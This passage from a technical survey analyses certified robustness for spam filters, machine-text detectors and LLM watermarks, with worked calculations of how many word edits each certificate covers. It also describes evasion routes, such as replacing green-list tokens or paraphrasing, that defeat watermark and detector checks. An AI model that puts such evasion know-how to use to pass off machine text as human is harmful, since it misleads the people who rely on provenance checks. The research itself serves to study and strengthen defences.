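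A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and uses the training data to find how many words to keep for each group. The results below compare it with the other methods. Each radius is a mean, measured in words, with misclassified texts counted as zero.

| Method | Spam: mean radius | Spam: accuracy | LUN: mean radius | LUN: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT-ED, 90% | 5.03 | 97.8% | 4.94 | 98.2% |
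| AdaptDel, minimum 90% | 6.25 | 97.7% | 5.65 | 97.9% |
| AdaptDel, minimum 95% | 11.58 | 97.7% | 9.64 | 96.2% |
| AdaptDel+ | 12.35 | 96.9% | 10.69 | 95.1% |

On film reviews, AdaptDel+ raised the mean radius only from 2.35 to 2.77 words, and on Yelp reviews from 0.75 to 0.77.

*AdaptDel* also reports gains of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the median number of certified texts. On spam, the median rose from about 10³⁹ texts with CERT-ED to about 10⁷³ with AdaptDel+. These figures are correct but are a poor guide to how much more editing the detector can withstand.

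Each extra edit allowed greatly increases the number of possible texts. In a 200-word text, with a vocabulary of about 50,000, there are about 1.4 million times as many ways to substitute seven words as to substitute six. Allowing insertions raises the number further. In CERT-ED's results on spam, raising the median radius from 6 to 10 multiplied the median number of certified texts by 10²⁸. At that rate, a gain of 34 orders of magnitude amounts to about five more edited words. Nearly all of the added texts are gibberish, because most random substitutions don't make sense.

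The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline, which here is a fixed deletion rate of 90%. At a fixed 95%, *CERT-ED* had already reached a median of 10⁶⁷ texts on spam with an accuracy of 97.8%. AdaptDel+ adds about six orders of magnitude to that, or roughly one edit, and loses almost a percentage point of accuracy. The results on LUN are similar. Most of the apparent gain thus comes from deleting more, and less from matching the rate to the length. Adapting the rate should matter most in collections whose texts vary widely in length, and on Yelp reviews the benefit was concentrated in the longest quarter.

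Larger certificates also made little difference against known attacks. *AdaptDel* ran five attack programs on 200 texts from each of three collections, and its results were broadly similar to CERT-ED's. For example, accuracy on spam under the TextFooler attack was 94% for AdaptDel and 95% for CERT-ED.

### A certificate without sampling

Smoothing needs thousands of runs of the base detector and leaves a small chance of error. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, avoid both with LipsLev, a method for building a classifier whose scores can change only by a limited amount for each character edited. The maximum change per edited character is the classifier's Lipschitz constant.

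Let g be the margin, the score of the winning class minus the score of its closest rival. If one character edit can change the margin by at most G, then k edits can change it by at most kG, and the certified radius is

⌊g / G⌋.

With a margin of 2.7 and a G of 1, two edits cannot change the verdict. Abad Rocamora and colleagues find G by computing a limit for each layer of the network and multiplying the limits together. During training they divide each layer by its limit, which keeps G at 1 or below. A single run of the network then gives the verdict and its radius.

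The method is very fast, but its certificates cover only small edits. On AG-News, the most accurate version classified 74.8% of the texts correctly. It certified 38.8% as both correct and safe against one character edit, and 13.9% against two. CERT-ED, at a 90% deletion rate, classified 91.7% of the same collection correctly and had a median certified radius of three words. The gap is wider than it looks because changing one word can take several character edits. Changing "safe" to "sound", for example, takes four.

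For a single edit, Abad Rocamora and colleagues could also measure robustness exactly by testing every possible edited version, up to about 86,000 per text. The classifier withstood every edit on 62.1% of the texts, but the proof failed to certify more than a third of these texts. Exhaustive testing took an average of 29 seconds per text, compared with about a hundredth of a second for the certificate.

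Forcing the scores to change slowly also lowers accuracy. On short film reviews, the constrained classifiers were right on only 63% to 67% of a validation set, while classifiers with ordinary training were right on 86% to 89% but had no certified texts. Results were better on a fake news collection, where one version was 98% accurate and certified 75% of texts against two edits, but that test used only 50 articles.

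LipsLev also does not yet apply to transformers, the architecture behind RoBERTa, modern language models and most current detectors. The experiments used networks with a single convolutional layer, which reads short overlapping stretches of characters. Standard transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant. They also read tokens instead of characters, so one changed letter can alter several tokens at once.

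### CluCERT's recovery factor

In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to get larger radii from masking for large language models. Their method first shortens the text to its most important words. It then masks some of these at random, fills the gaps with words of similar meaning, and groups the resulting copies by meaning. Only the copies in the largest group count in the vote.

The certificate covers substitutions only. For a text of n words, of which each copy keeps s, the usual masking bound says that changing d words can shift any class's vote share by at most

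Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. This is the probability that a copy keeps at least one edited word, so it plays the role of 1 − pʳ in the deletion proof. Wang and colleagues replace Δ with γΔ. The recovery factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and is supposed to capture how reliably the filled-in words restore the meaning. A smaller γ gives a larger radius.

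The detector that looks for "zebra" shows that this bound can fail for any γ below 1. If a 200-word email doesn't contain "zebra", each copy keeps 20 of its words, and the filling step never produces "zebra", then the vote for "spam" is unanimous. With γ = 1, the formula gives a radius of 6. With γ = 0.8, it gives 9, but changing seven words to "zebra" cuts the vote to 0.47 and flips the verdict. With γ = 0.5, it gives a radius of 180, which is 90% of the email.

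Estimating γ more carefully from copies of the original email would not help, because none of those copies contains "zebra". A sound value must bound the detector's reaction to every word an adversary might choose. If we know only how the detector votes on the original, the only sound value is 1, which eliminates the claimed improvement.

The filling step may still invalidate the masking proof, which requires two copies to be identical once the mask has covered all the edited words. In Wang and colleagues' example, the new words are substitutes for the masked ones, so an edited word can influence its own replacement and the copies may differ.

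Counting only the largest group can also distort the vote. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 copies form the largest group and all vote "spam", while the other 600 are scattered over smaller groups and vote "not spam". The filtered vote is unanimously "spam", although only 40% of all copies voted that way. One could define the filtered vote as the smoothed detector's verdict, but the proof would then have to show how far an edit can change the groups. Wang and colleagues prove that filtering increases the radius whenever it increases the winner's share of the vote, but this does not show that the larger radius is safe.

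The radius also applies to the shortened text, not to the original that the adversary edits. A language model selects which words to keep, and a single edit to the original might change several of those selections. A radius of 3 for the shortened text therefore does not guarantee that the verdict on the original will stay the same after even one edit.

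## What a deletion certificate could do for a human-versus-machine detector

The deletion proof would apply to a human-versus-machine detector just as it does to a spam filter, but there appears to be no published edit-distance certificate for such a detector. *A Certified Robust Watermark For Large Language Models* (2024) uses smoothing to certify a watermark verifier. We therefore have to infer what a certificate could do for a detector from the published formula, other text tasks, and measurements of how well detectors perform on very little text.

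### The nearest existing guarantee

The closest result is a theorem by Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*. In their model, each token of an altered machine text comes from the language model with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise from any distribution the adversary likes. They prove that reliable detection is impossible when

ε ≥ 1 − e^(−D),

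where D measures how far the model is from the human style that most resembles it. To compute D, take the token and context where the model's probability exceeds that human style's by the largest factor, and take the logarithm of the factor. If the largest factor is 2, the boundary is at ε = 0.5. Below the boundary, they construct a test whose worst-case error rates both shrink to zero as the text gets longer.

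This guarantee applies to long texts in general and gives no radius for a particular 200-token essay. It also assumes that the adversary cannot read the finished text and then choose which words to change. The test requires knowing the distribution of human writing, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is generally unavailable.

The proof did lead to a practical improvement, a floor on each token's score that keeps a few odd words from outweighing the rest. When 20% of the machine text was replaced at random with human text, the floor raised Binoculars' true positive rate by 27 percentage points at a 5% false positive rate. The floor doesn't produce a certificate, because changing one word also changes the probabilities that the reference model gives to the words after it.

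### How many tokens survive

The following calculation is an inference from the *RS-Del* formula, not a published result. Even a unanimous vote certifies r edits only if pʳ ≥ ν, where p is the deletion rate and ν is the vote share that the verdict needs. The rate must therefore be at least ν^(1/r). In a text of L tokens, the average number that survive deletion is then

L(1 − p) ≤ L(1 − ν^(1/r)) ≤ ln(1/ν) / ρ,

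where ρ = r/L is the share of the text that the adversary may edit. The last step uses the fact that 1 − e^(−x) is never more than x.

For a 200-token text, 40 edits and an ordinary majority vote, the bound is 0.693/0.2, or about 3.5 tokens, and the exact figure is 3.4. The base detector would have to judge authorship from fragments like "inspected Monday safe tomorrow", and about 3% of the copies would be empty.

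A lower threshold leaves more text. If 5% of the votes are enough to flag a text as machine-written, the bound rises to 15 tokens and the exact figure to 14.4.

| Edits certified in 200 tokens | Tokens left, ν = 0.5 | Tokens left, ν = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 | 90 |
| 10 | 13 | 52 |
| 20 | 6.8 | 28 |
| 40 | 3.4 | 14 |
| 70 (average rewording by the same model) | 2.0 | 8.4 |

These figures are all upper limits that assume a unanimous vote. If the detector labels only 90% of the copies "machine", the figures for 40 edits fall to about 2.5 and 9.3 tokens.

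### How detectors do on short texts

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, cut human and machine passages to between 10 and 200 tokens and set a separate threshold for each length, aiming for 5% false positives. Binoculars, the best of their three detectors, caught 59% of machine passages at 200 tokens, 29% at 100, 22% at 50 and 11% at 10. A detector based on plain log-likelihood caught 3.7% at 10 tokens, no better than flagging at random.

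These detectors average a score over tokens, so the average is noisier for shorter texts. In Janga and Zhan's formula, halving the typical difference between human and machine tokens quadruples the length needed. They estimate that the log-likelihood detector would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of machine texts at this false positive rate.

The separate thresholds matter too, because Binoculars flagged 29% of human-written 10-token passages when it used the threshold for 200-token passages. Deletion leaves copies of varying length, so a smoothed detector would need either thresholds that depend on each copy's length or training on such copies.

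Other detectors do better on short texts, though most still lose accuracy. Shill and Nandi found that Fast-DetectGPT's true positive rate, at 1% false positives, fell from 72% to 32% when they cut texts to 50 words. Binoculars stayed stable in their test, which used different texts and generators from Janga and Zhan's. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) reports that every detector performed worse when student essays were shortened from about 300 words to 50, with a trained RoBERTa classifier declining the least. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports that a trained detector for Kazakh caught 67% of 50-word machine excerpts at 1.3% false positives.

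Pangram, a commercial detector, has the best results. Jabarian and Imas found its error rates close to zero even on passages of 50 words or fewer. Its competitors GPTZero and OriginalityAI struggled with very short samples, according to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near perfect results in AI text detection tests study reveals*.

Suppose a detector of this quality needs 50 words, and that 50 scattered words work as well as 50 consecutive ones. On a 200-word text, the deletion rate could then be at most 75%. The certificate would cover at most two edits with a majority vote, or ten with ν = 0.05.

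### Why scattered words are worse than short passages

That supposition is optimistic, because all the tests above used intact passages and deletion also destroys word order. Single words often indicate an email's topic or whether it is spam. For example, "refinance" is evidence of spam regardless of the words around it. This helps explain why heavy deletion barely hurt the spam filter in *CERT-ED*.

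Many authorship detectors instead rely on the probability of each token given the tokens before it. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (Wang, Rushing and colleagues, 2026) writes out the scores of several leading ones, including Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT. Deletion changes the preceding tokens, which makes both human and machine text look improbable. In the bridge passage, "tomorrow" is unsurprising after "Traffic can resume", but in the fragment it follows "inspected Monday safe", where a language model would give it a low probability no matter who wrote the passage.

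A classifier trained on fragments could instead learn from vocabulary, which carries some signal. In *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026), vocabulary and readability features helped most on unfamiliar data. Deletion would preserve some of the vocabulary but not the sentence lengths that readability scores usually depend on.

Word choice alone seems to be a much weaker signal than the whole text. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) tested detectors on scientific prose by frontier models at a 0.1% false positive rate. A simple classifier using single words and adjacent pairs caught 36% of the machine text, and a fine-tuned model with 27 billion parameters caught 96%. Some of that difference must come from the larger model's general ability rather than from word order. But the simple classifier was also given whole passages,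 whereas at a 90% deletion rate only one adjacent pair in a hundred survives.

### Voting helps accuracy more than radius

A smoothed detector can be accurate even when its base detector is poor, because the vote combines thousands of fragments. If the base detector flags 60% of the fragments in every machine text and 40% in every human text, a majority vote is always right. This may be how the spam filter stayed accurate at a 99% deletion rate.

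The radius, however, depends on the gap between the machine text's vote share and the human text's. Certifying a machine text for r edits requires a vote share of at least 1 + ν − pʳ, where ν is the flagging threshold and p is the deletion rate. A human text goes unflagged only if its share is below ν, so the two shares must differ by more than 1 − pʳ, whatever the threshold. At a 95% deletion rate, a gap of 20 points supports at most four edits.

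Averaged over many texts, this gap is the base detector's true positive rate on fragments minus its false positive rate on them. To certify every machine text and clear every human one, a smoothed detector needs an average gap at least as large as the figures below, which are again inferred from the formula. The last column gives Binoculars' gap on Janga and Zhan's intact passages of the same length. All gaps are in percentage points.

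| Tokens left of 200 | Needed for 1 edit | Needed for 5 edits | Needed for 40 edits | Binoculars, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 23 | 87 | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 41 | 99 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 | 76 | nearly 100 | 17 |
| 100 | 50 | 97 | nearly 100 | 25 |

At this threshold, Binoculars could hardly support a certificate for one edit, let alone 40. A different threshold might widen its gap, and a detector that certified only some machine texts could work with a smaller gap.

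The most encouraging evidence comes from *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), which trained separate detectors for each length of academic text. On 25 characters, perhaps four words, a RoBERTa classifier reached an AUROC of 0.874. That implies a gap between true and false positive rates of about 50 points or more at the best threshold. Certifying 40 edits with four tokens left would require a gap of about 55 points.

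So the arithmetic does not rule out a useful certificate in a narrow domain. But those 25 characters were consecutive, and the gap is an average, whereas each machine text needs a high enough vote share of its own. Testing whether such a certificate is achievable would require training a base detector on text with parts deleted.

### Certifying only the machine verdict

An evader wants machine text to pass as human, rarely the reverse, so it makes sense to certify only the "machine" verdict. Lowering ν from 0.5 to 0.05 lets the base detector see roughly four times as many tokens for the same 40 certified edits. But the gap between the vote shares must then be 95 points instead of 50, which requires the base detector to be nearly perfect.

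False positives are the bigger problem. Let f be the share of all human fragments that the base detector flags. A human text is flagged only if at least a share ν of its fragments are flagged, so at most f/ν of human texts can be flagged. If f is 1%, that is up to 2% of human texts at ν = 0.5, but up to 20% at ν = 0.05. To guarantee a false positive rate of at most 1% at ν = 0.05, the base detector could flag no more than one human fragment in 2,000.

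This is a worst case, in which the mistaken votes fall on as few texts as possible while still flagging each of them. Spreading the votes evenly would be harmless at f = 1% but not at f = 5%, the rate Janga and Zhan aimed for, because at 5% the average human text would be right at the threshold.

The malware detector in *RS-Del*, by contrast, kept its accuracy with a threshold of about this size, but deleting 99.5% of a typical file still left roughly a thousand bytes.

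Human writers would also lose their certificate, whereas benign files would keep a small one. At the deletion rate that 40 edits require, even a unanimous "human" vote has a radius of 0, so a student who changes one word of an essay has no guarantee of still being cleared.

### Longer documents and adaptive rates

The bound on surviving tokens, ln(1/ν)/ρ, does not depend on the text's length L. If an adversary rewords a fifth of the text, the base detector is left with the same three or four tokens whether the text has 200 tokens or 2,000. A longer text does provide more fragments to vote on, which may make the verdict more accurate.

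Length helps against a fixed number of edits. Forty edits are 2% of a 2,000-token report, so about 34 tokens can survive deletion with a majority vote, and about 144 with ν = 0.05. A long document is therefore a reasonable candidate for a certificate against light manual editing, but not against a paraphrasing tool that edits every paragraph.

The deletion rate has to rise with text length to gain that benefit, as it does in *AdaptDel*. For the detector that needs 50 words, a fixed deletion rate of 75% gives a certificate that covers at most two edits, however long the text is. An adaptive rate would delete 95% of a 1,000-word article and could cover up to 13 edits. That is still close to 1% of the text, about the same share as two edits in a 200-word text.

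Adapting the deletion rate to text length cannot avoid the bound either. An adversary who only substitutes words leaves the length unchanged, so the deletion rate stays the same and the fixed-rate bound applies to that text. *AdaptDel* suggests that rates depending on more than length might improve certificates further, but it doesn't develop such a method.

### Deleting whole sentences

*RS-Del* allows deletion of blocks instead of single tokens, such as machine instructions in malware. A detector for prose could delete whole sentences, which would leave each surviving sentence intact and let the base detector use next-word probabilities again.

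Consider a 200-token text made of ten 20-token sentences, with all 40 edits confined to two of them, so that the certificate has to cover two changed sentences. With a majority vote, deletion can leave an average of 2.9 sentences, or about 59 tokens of ordinary prose. With ν = 0.05, it can leave 7.8 sentences. The measurements on short intact passages apply fairly directly to this case, and a good trained detector might be able to classify what remains.

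But changing a single word now counts as editing a whole sentence. If the 40 edits fall at random, each sentence has only about a 1% chance of going unedited, so the certificate would usually need a radius of all ten sentences. Every text of up to ten sentences lies within that radius, including those written by people. An adversary can also use two units of the radius by splitting one sentence in two, since the certificate counts this as a substitution and an insertion.

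Sentence deletion would therefore suit a case in which a student rewrites only the introduction, though most paraphrasing changes nearly every sentence.

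## Noise in embedding space and a watermark certified with it

Random deletion treats every replacement word alike, whether it is a close synonym or nonsense. Adding noise to word embeddings can distinguish between them. Each noisy copy of the text keeps every word but alters its embedding, so swapping a word for one with a similar embedding makes little difference, and a certificate can cover many such swaps. One watermark for language models uses this kind of noise, and its designers calculate that most of its certificates cover about 44 replaced tokens.

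### Words and positions

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, developed the method for text classifiers. They pad or cut every text to a fixed length n and store it as an embedding table, which holds a vector for each word, and a position table, which records where each word stands. Replacing a word changes only the embedding table, and moving a word changes only the position table.

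An insertion changes both the embedding table and the position table. If the text already fills all n places, the last word drops out and the new word takes its row in the embedding table. The position table then changes to put that row where the word was inserted.

Each type of edit has its own random change and its own measure of distance.

| Edit | Random change to each copy | What the certificate limits |
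|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | Swap words for synonyms, favouring close ones | Sum of the synonyms' ranks |
| Reordering | Shuffle words within groups | Total number of places moved |
| Insertion | Shuffle all words and add Gaussian noise to embeddings | Places moved and embedding distance |
| Deletion | Shuffle all words and blank some out | Places moved and number of words blanked |

Synonyms are ranked by closeness, starting at 1 for the closest, so a synonym radius of 200 covers replacing every word in a 50-word sentence with any of its four closest synonyms. The insertion method can in principle handle all four edits, and the watermark uses a version of it.

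### The two radii

The formulas use five quantities:

- p_A is a lower bound on the winning verdict's share of the vote over all noisy copies.
- p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. With two possible verdicts, it is 1 − p_A.
- σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise added to every number in the embedding table.
- λ is the size of the groups within which words are shuffled.
- Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.91) = 1.34.

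For two verdicts, the radii are

embedding radius = σΦ⁻¹(p_A),

position radius = λ(p_A − p_B).

The embedding distance between two texts is the square root of the sum of squared changes in the embedding table. The position distance is the total number of places that words have moved.

If the base detector labels 91% of the noisy copies "watermarked", the most fragile detector consistent with that vote has a flat boundary perpendicular to the adversary's change. The original text's embedding lies 1.34σ from this boundary, because Gaussian noise crosses a boundary at that distance 9% of the time. The adversary must move the embedding to the boundary to reduce the vote to one half, so the embedding radius is about 20 when σ = 15.

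Zhang and colleagues argue that moving one word by one place changes any verdict's vote share by at most 1/(2λ). The leading verdict's share may fall by that much while the runner-up's rises by the same amount, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 1/λ per place. With λ = 200 and 91% of the vote for the leading verdict, the radius is 164 places.

### A watermark with a neural verifier

Feng, Liu and colleagues apply both radii in *A Certified Robust Watermark For Large Language Models*, which they present as the first certified watermark for language models. The claim holds only for certificates based on smoothing, because Zhao and colleagues had already proved that their watermark withstands a limited number of edits. Earlier work had also used smoothing to certify other kinds of watermark. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* covers marks in the models themselves,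 and Jiang, Guo and colleagues cover marks in images in *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark*.

The scheme has two neural networks that share an embedding layer. During generation, one network takes as input the 20 most likely next tokens, each with the two tokens before it, and selects some of the 20 to make more likely. The other network, the verifier, takes a finished text and estimates the probability that it carries the watermark.

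Feng and colleagues trained the verifier on 5,000 watermarked texts from GPT-2 and 5,000 unwatermarked texts from DBpedia, a collection drawn from Wikipedia. They tested it on 500 watermarked texts and 500 unwatermarked ones from C4, a collection of web pages. After trying several noise levels, they chose σ = 15 and λ = 200.

All the watermarked texts came from language models, while the unwatermarked texts came from existing collections, so the verifier may partly have learned to tell machine text from human text. No certificate can fix this problem. A test on unwatermarked machine text would have shown whether the verifier had learned this distinction. Without one, the reported false positive rates don't measure how often the verifier would attribute another model's text to the watermark's owner.

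### Certified and measured results

About 80% of the certified embedding radii were above 20. The paraphrasing results are empirical, not certified. The table below gives true positive rates for text that LLaMA-7B generated by random sampling. Unigram is the watermark of Zhao and colleagues, and SIR is one designed to survive paraphrasing. Feng and colleagues set both to the same false positive rate as their own verifier.

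| Change to the text | False positive rate | Feng and colleagues | Unigram | SIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| DIPPER, wording only | 3.0% | 77.0% | 68.7% | 79.4% |
| DIPPER, wording and order | 3.0% | 76.4% | 63.1% | 72.5% |
| Rewriting by GPT-3.5 | 0.8% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 70.1% |

The verifier's training examples came from GPT-2, and it still detected 93.6% of watermarked text from that model after DIPPER changed the wording. In 200-token windows with 125 watermarked tokens and 75 human ones, it detected 82%, with no false positives. Results were much worse on 50-token texts and levelled off at around 150 tokens.

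Feng and colleagues could not set the verifier's false positive rate to a chosen value, and it varied between tests, reaching 5.4% in one. This makes some results hard to compare. For example, training with shuffled positions raised the detection rate after paraphrasing with the heavier DIPPER setting from 68.8% to 76.4%, but the false positive rate also rose from 1.4% to 3.0%.

None of these paraphrasing results tests the certificates, because Feng and colleagues did not report how far the paraphrases had moved.

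### How many words fit into a radius of 20

An embedding radius means little until someone converts it into a number of word changes. Zhang and colleagues criticised an earlier method, CISS, for giving a radius without this conversion. Feng and colleagues attempt it and conclude that a radius of 20 covers about 44 random replacements on average.

If k replacements each change an embedding by a distance d, the total distance is d√k. The certificate requires this to be less than 20, so

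k < (20/d)².

Feng and colleagues give the average distance between two token embeddings as 3.2, which allows 39 replacements. Their figure of 44 replacements corresponds to a distance of 3.0. Even 39 is slightly too high, because the formula squares the distances, which gives large ones more weight. If the distances had a standard deviation of 1, the average case would be about 35 replacements.

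An adversary doesn't have to choose replacements at random. Most of the embeddings have lengths between 1 and 3, so two of them can be up to 6 apart if they point in opposite directions.

| Distance per replacement | Replacements within a radius of 20 | Share of a 200-token text |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, implied by the claim | 44 | 22% |
| 3.2, the stated average | 39 | 20% |
| 4 | 24 | 12% |
| 6 | 11 | 6% |

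At a distance of 4, a 25th replacement would reach the radius exactly, and the theorem covers only smaller changes.

These figures count tokens, and the verifier keeps one row for each of the language model's tokens, so replacing a three-token word changes three rows. Still, 11 arbitrary replacements would be more than the six edits that deletion certifies at a 90% rate. But the average rewording of machine text described earlier takes about 70 edits in a text of this length, and many of those are insertions and deletions.

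### One word at the front

Adding "The" to the front of the 13-word bridge passage, in an input with 14 places, moves each original word one place. The new word fills the empty row at the end, and that row moves 13 places to the front. The position distance is 13 + 13 = 26, but if λ equals the number of places, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of at most 14.

In a full 200-token text, the same insertion has a position distance of 398, but the radius can't exceed 200 when λ = 200. Counting the shifted text as 200 replacements with no movement doesn't help, because the embedding distance would then be about 3.2 × √200 = 45. With a 91% vote, the position radius covers an insertion only if at most 81 tokens follow it.

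*CERT-ED* turns this into a general argument in its Appendix F. To cover any r insertions or any r deletions in a full text of n words, where r is at most n/2, the position radius must be at least

2r(n − r).

That is 2(n − 1) for one edit, while the largest available radius is n. Since 2(n − 1) ≤ n only when n ≤ 2, the guarantee translates into an edit-distance radius of zero for longer texts.

This argument applies to texts that fill the input. A text that fills less than half of it can use a nearby empty place, so one insertion at the front may fit within the position radius. But *CERT-ED* also argues that the embedding radius must exceed the largest distance between any two words to cover an arbitrary inserted word, and that the radii in *Text-CRS* are smaller than that.

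Zhang and colleagues' own figures support this. With BERT embeddings, a radius of 2 covered about 53% of random insertions chosen from the five nearest words, but only 11% of those chosen from the 50 nearest. They also report an average certified accuracy of 79.3% against an attack that inserts synonyms. But that test started from texts the attack had already altered, so it does not show that certificates on the original texts covered the insertions.

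### Whether both radii hold at once

Under the watermark's theorem, the verdict survives any change that stays within both radii at once. Feng and colleagues don't prove this, but cite *Text-CRS* and the 2019 paper by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter that derived the Gaussian radius. The Gaussian result doesn't cover positions, and the *Text-CRS* proof for combined changes assumes that the shuffle makes every word order equally likely.

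That assumption matters because each radius uses the whole margin of the vote. With a 95% vote, σ = 15 and λ = 200, the radii are 24.7 for embeddings and 180 for positions. By the position formula, a reordering with a distance of 90 could reduce the vote to 72.5%, which would leave an embedding radius of only 9.

The position radius is also doubtful when the shuffle is only partial. Zhang and colleagues' proof adds an independent random shift to each word's position, but their procedure shuffles words within groups. Suppose the groups are consecutive blocks of 100 tokens, and a base detector returns "watermarked" only if a particular token is among the first 100. If that token is in place 100, every vote is "watermarked" and the formula gives a radius of 100. But swapping it with the token in place 101, a change of distance 2, reverses every vote.

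Both problems disappear if the shuffle is complete. The copies then contain no information about the original order, so no reordering can affect the vote, and the whole margin is available for changes to embeddings. With λ = 200, the shuffle is complete for texts of up to 200 tokens. The test texts had at least 200 tokens, so any longer than that may have needed a second group. The theorem should state this condition, and when it holds, the position radius should be unlimited.

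### The best case for embedding certificates

A complete shuffle also answers the first part of *CERT-ED*'s objection. Inserting a word at the front no longer adds any distance for changed positions, and r edits change at most r rows of the embedding table, wherever they occur. If no two embeddings are more than 6 apart, a valid embedding radius of 20 would cover any 11 token edits, including insertions and deletions, and many more if the edits used similar words. The radii in *Text-CRS* are much smaller, so this answer doesn't work there, but it could work for the watermark.

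A complete shuffle makes the verifier's task hard because the generator chooses which tokens to favour based on the two before them, and shuffling hides which tokens those were. The verifier can still succeed if the generator favours some tokens regardless of context, or if the verifier is partly detecting machine text in general.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues handle insertions without shuffling, using a distance that first aligns two sequences of embeddings, much as edit distance aligns two texts. An inserted vector increases the distance only by its own length, which averages 2.5 for the watermark's tokens. The vectors after it add nothing, even though their positions have shifted. However, the researchers' certificates cover only very small edits.

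### The missing confidence bound

Both radii are valid only if p_A is a true lower bound. Zhang and colleagues compute it from a second batch of copies, as *CERT-ED* does, and use 100,000 copies at 99.9% confidence. Feng and colleagues' published algorithm counts the votes in a single batch and tests whether the two verdicts could be equally likely, without computing a lower bound. Passing that test shows that the winner's true share is above one half, which by itself does not certify any fixed positive radius.

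If all 100 copies are classified as watermarked, the observed share is 1 and the formula gives an infinite radius. Using the 99.9% lower confidence bound of 0.933 instead gives a valid radius of 22.5. If all of 1,000 copies are classified as watermarked, the valid radius is about 37. The experiments may have used the lower bound, but the algorithm as published does not guarantee the radii it returns.

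In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) find that the bound can be computed with 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than usual, with little loss.

The reported radii may also be too large. The certified regions of a watermarked text and a plain text cannot overlap, because the verifier would have to give both verdicts in the overlap. If 80% of the 1,000 test texts have radii above 20, then at least 300 texts of each kind have such radii, and any two of these with opposite verdicts must be at least 40 apart.

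At the average distance of 3.2, two 200-token texts with no tokens in common are about 45 apart. After a complete shuffle, however, tokens they share add nothing to the distance. If they share 50, mostly punctuation marks and words like "the", the distance is about 39, and the two radii can't both exceed 20. Longer texts, or larger distances between the words people actually use, could remove the conflict. A missing confidence bound could also explain it.

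### Later work

No later watermark for language models appears to have a Gaussian certificate of this kind. Newer certificates for text classifiers mostly use other random changes, such as deletion in *AdaptDel* and masking in *CluCERT* by Wang and colleagues.

The Gaussian formula suits data whose distances already have a clear meaning. *MARCO* (2026) applies it to a watermark in the three-dimensional structure of proteins. The radius limits how far an adversary can move the atoms, so it does not need to be translated into word edits.

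For text, *PASA* (Ai and He, 2026) also uses embeddings but does not use a radius. It divides the vocabulary into four clusters of tokens with similar embeddings and puts the watermark in the sequence of clusters, so swapping a token for another in its cluster leaves the watermark intact. Its theorem limits the errors an adversary can cause by choosing any text the scheme treats as equivalent to the original.

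They also tested the scheme with DIPPER, whose insertions and reordering can take a text outside that set. At a 1% false positive rate, the verifier detected 54% to 59% of the paraphrased texts, compared with 31% to 48% for a standard token-level watermark.

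## Certificates from counting watermark evidence

Many watermark verifiers add up evidence token by token, which makes them easy to certify. If one edit can remove only a limited amount of evidence, a text with evidence well above the detection threshold will still be detected after several edits. The calculation doesn't require noisy copies or voting. In the 200-token example below, it guarantees detection after any 21 token edits, compared with six for random deletion at a 90% rate.

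### Counting green tokens

The best-known scheme of this kind is the green-list watermark, often called KGW, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023. At each step, the generator uses the secret key to split the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of the tokens, and a red list. It then adds a constant δ to the model's raw score for every green token, which multiplies the odds of choosing a green token by e^δ. With δ = 2, a model that would otherwise choose a green token half the time does so 88% of the time.

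The verifier uses the key to rebuild the lists. If G of a text's n tokens are green, it computes

z = (G − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ)).

The numerator is the number of green tokens minus the number expected in unmarked text. The denominator is the standard deviation the count would have if each token were independently green with probability γ. The verifier flags the text if z exceeds a threshold, often 4. Hong, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Signature filtering*, give a nominal false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000 for a threshold of 4.

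If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-token text without a watermark has an expected count of 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.07. A text with 150 green tokens therefore has a z-score of 7.07. The verifier flags any 200-token text with more than 100 + 4 × 7.07 = 128.3 green tokens, so this text exceeds the threshold by 21.7 tokens.

In KGW, the split depends on one or more preceding tokens. The word "bridge" might be green after "the" and red after "a", so changing one word can recolour the words after it. Unigram, the scheme of Zhao and colleagues, uses the same split throughout, so changing a token affects only that token's colour, and word order doesn't matter. Moving the last sentence of the bridge passage to the front takes eight edits but leaves Unigram's count unchanged.

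### The worst-case bound

*Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* states the certificate in a general form. Let S be the text's total score and τ the threshold. Suppose that one edit can change at most R token scores, each by at most B. Then b edits can lower the total by at most bRB, and the verifier still flags the text if

S − τ > bRB.

For green tokens, B is 1. R is 1 with a fixed split and c + 1 if each split depends on the c tokens before it. The margin of 21.7 therefore covers 21 substitutions with a fixed split, 10 if the split depends on one earlier token, and 4 if it depends on four. The bound is exact with a fixed split because an adversary who knows the lists can replace 22 green tokens with red ones, which leaves 128 green tokens and lowers z to 3.96.

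Insertions and deletions also change the text's length, and the threshold moves with it. In the example, the green count must exceed n/2 + 2√n. With a fixed split, inserting a red token leaves the count at 150 but raises the threshold by about 0.57. Deleting a green token lowers the count by 1 and the threshold by 0.57, so the margin shrinks by only 0.43. A substitution costs a full point. The largest safe numbers for each kind of edit are:

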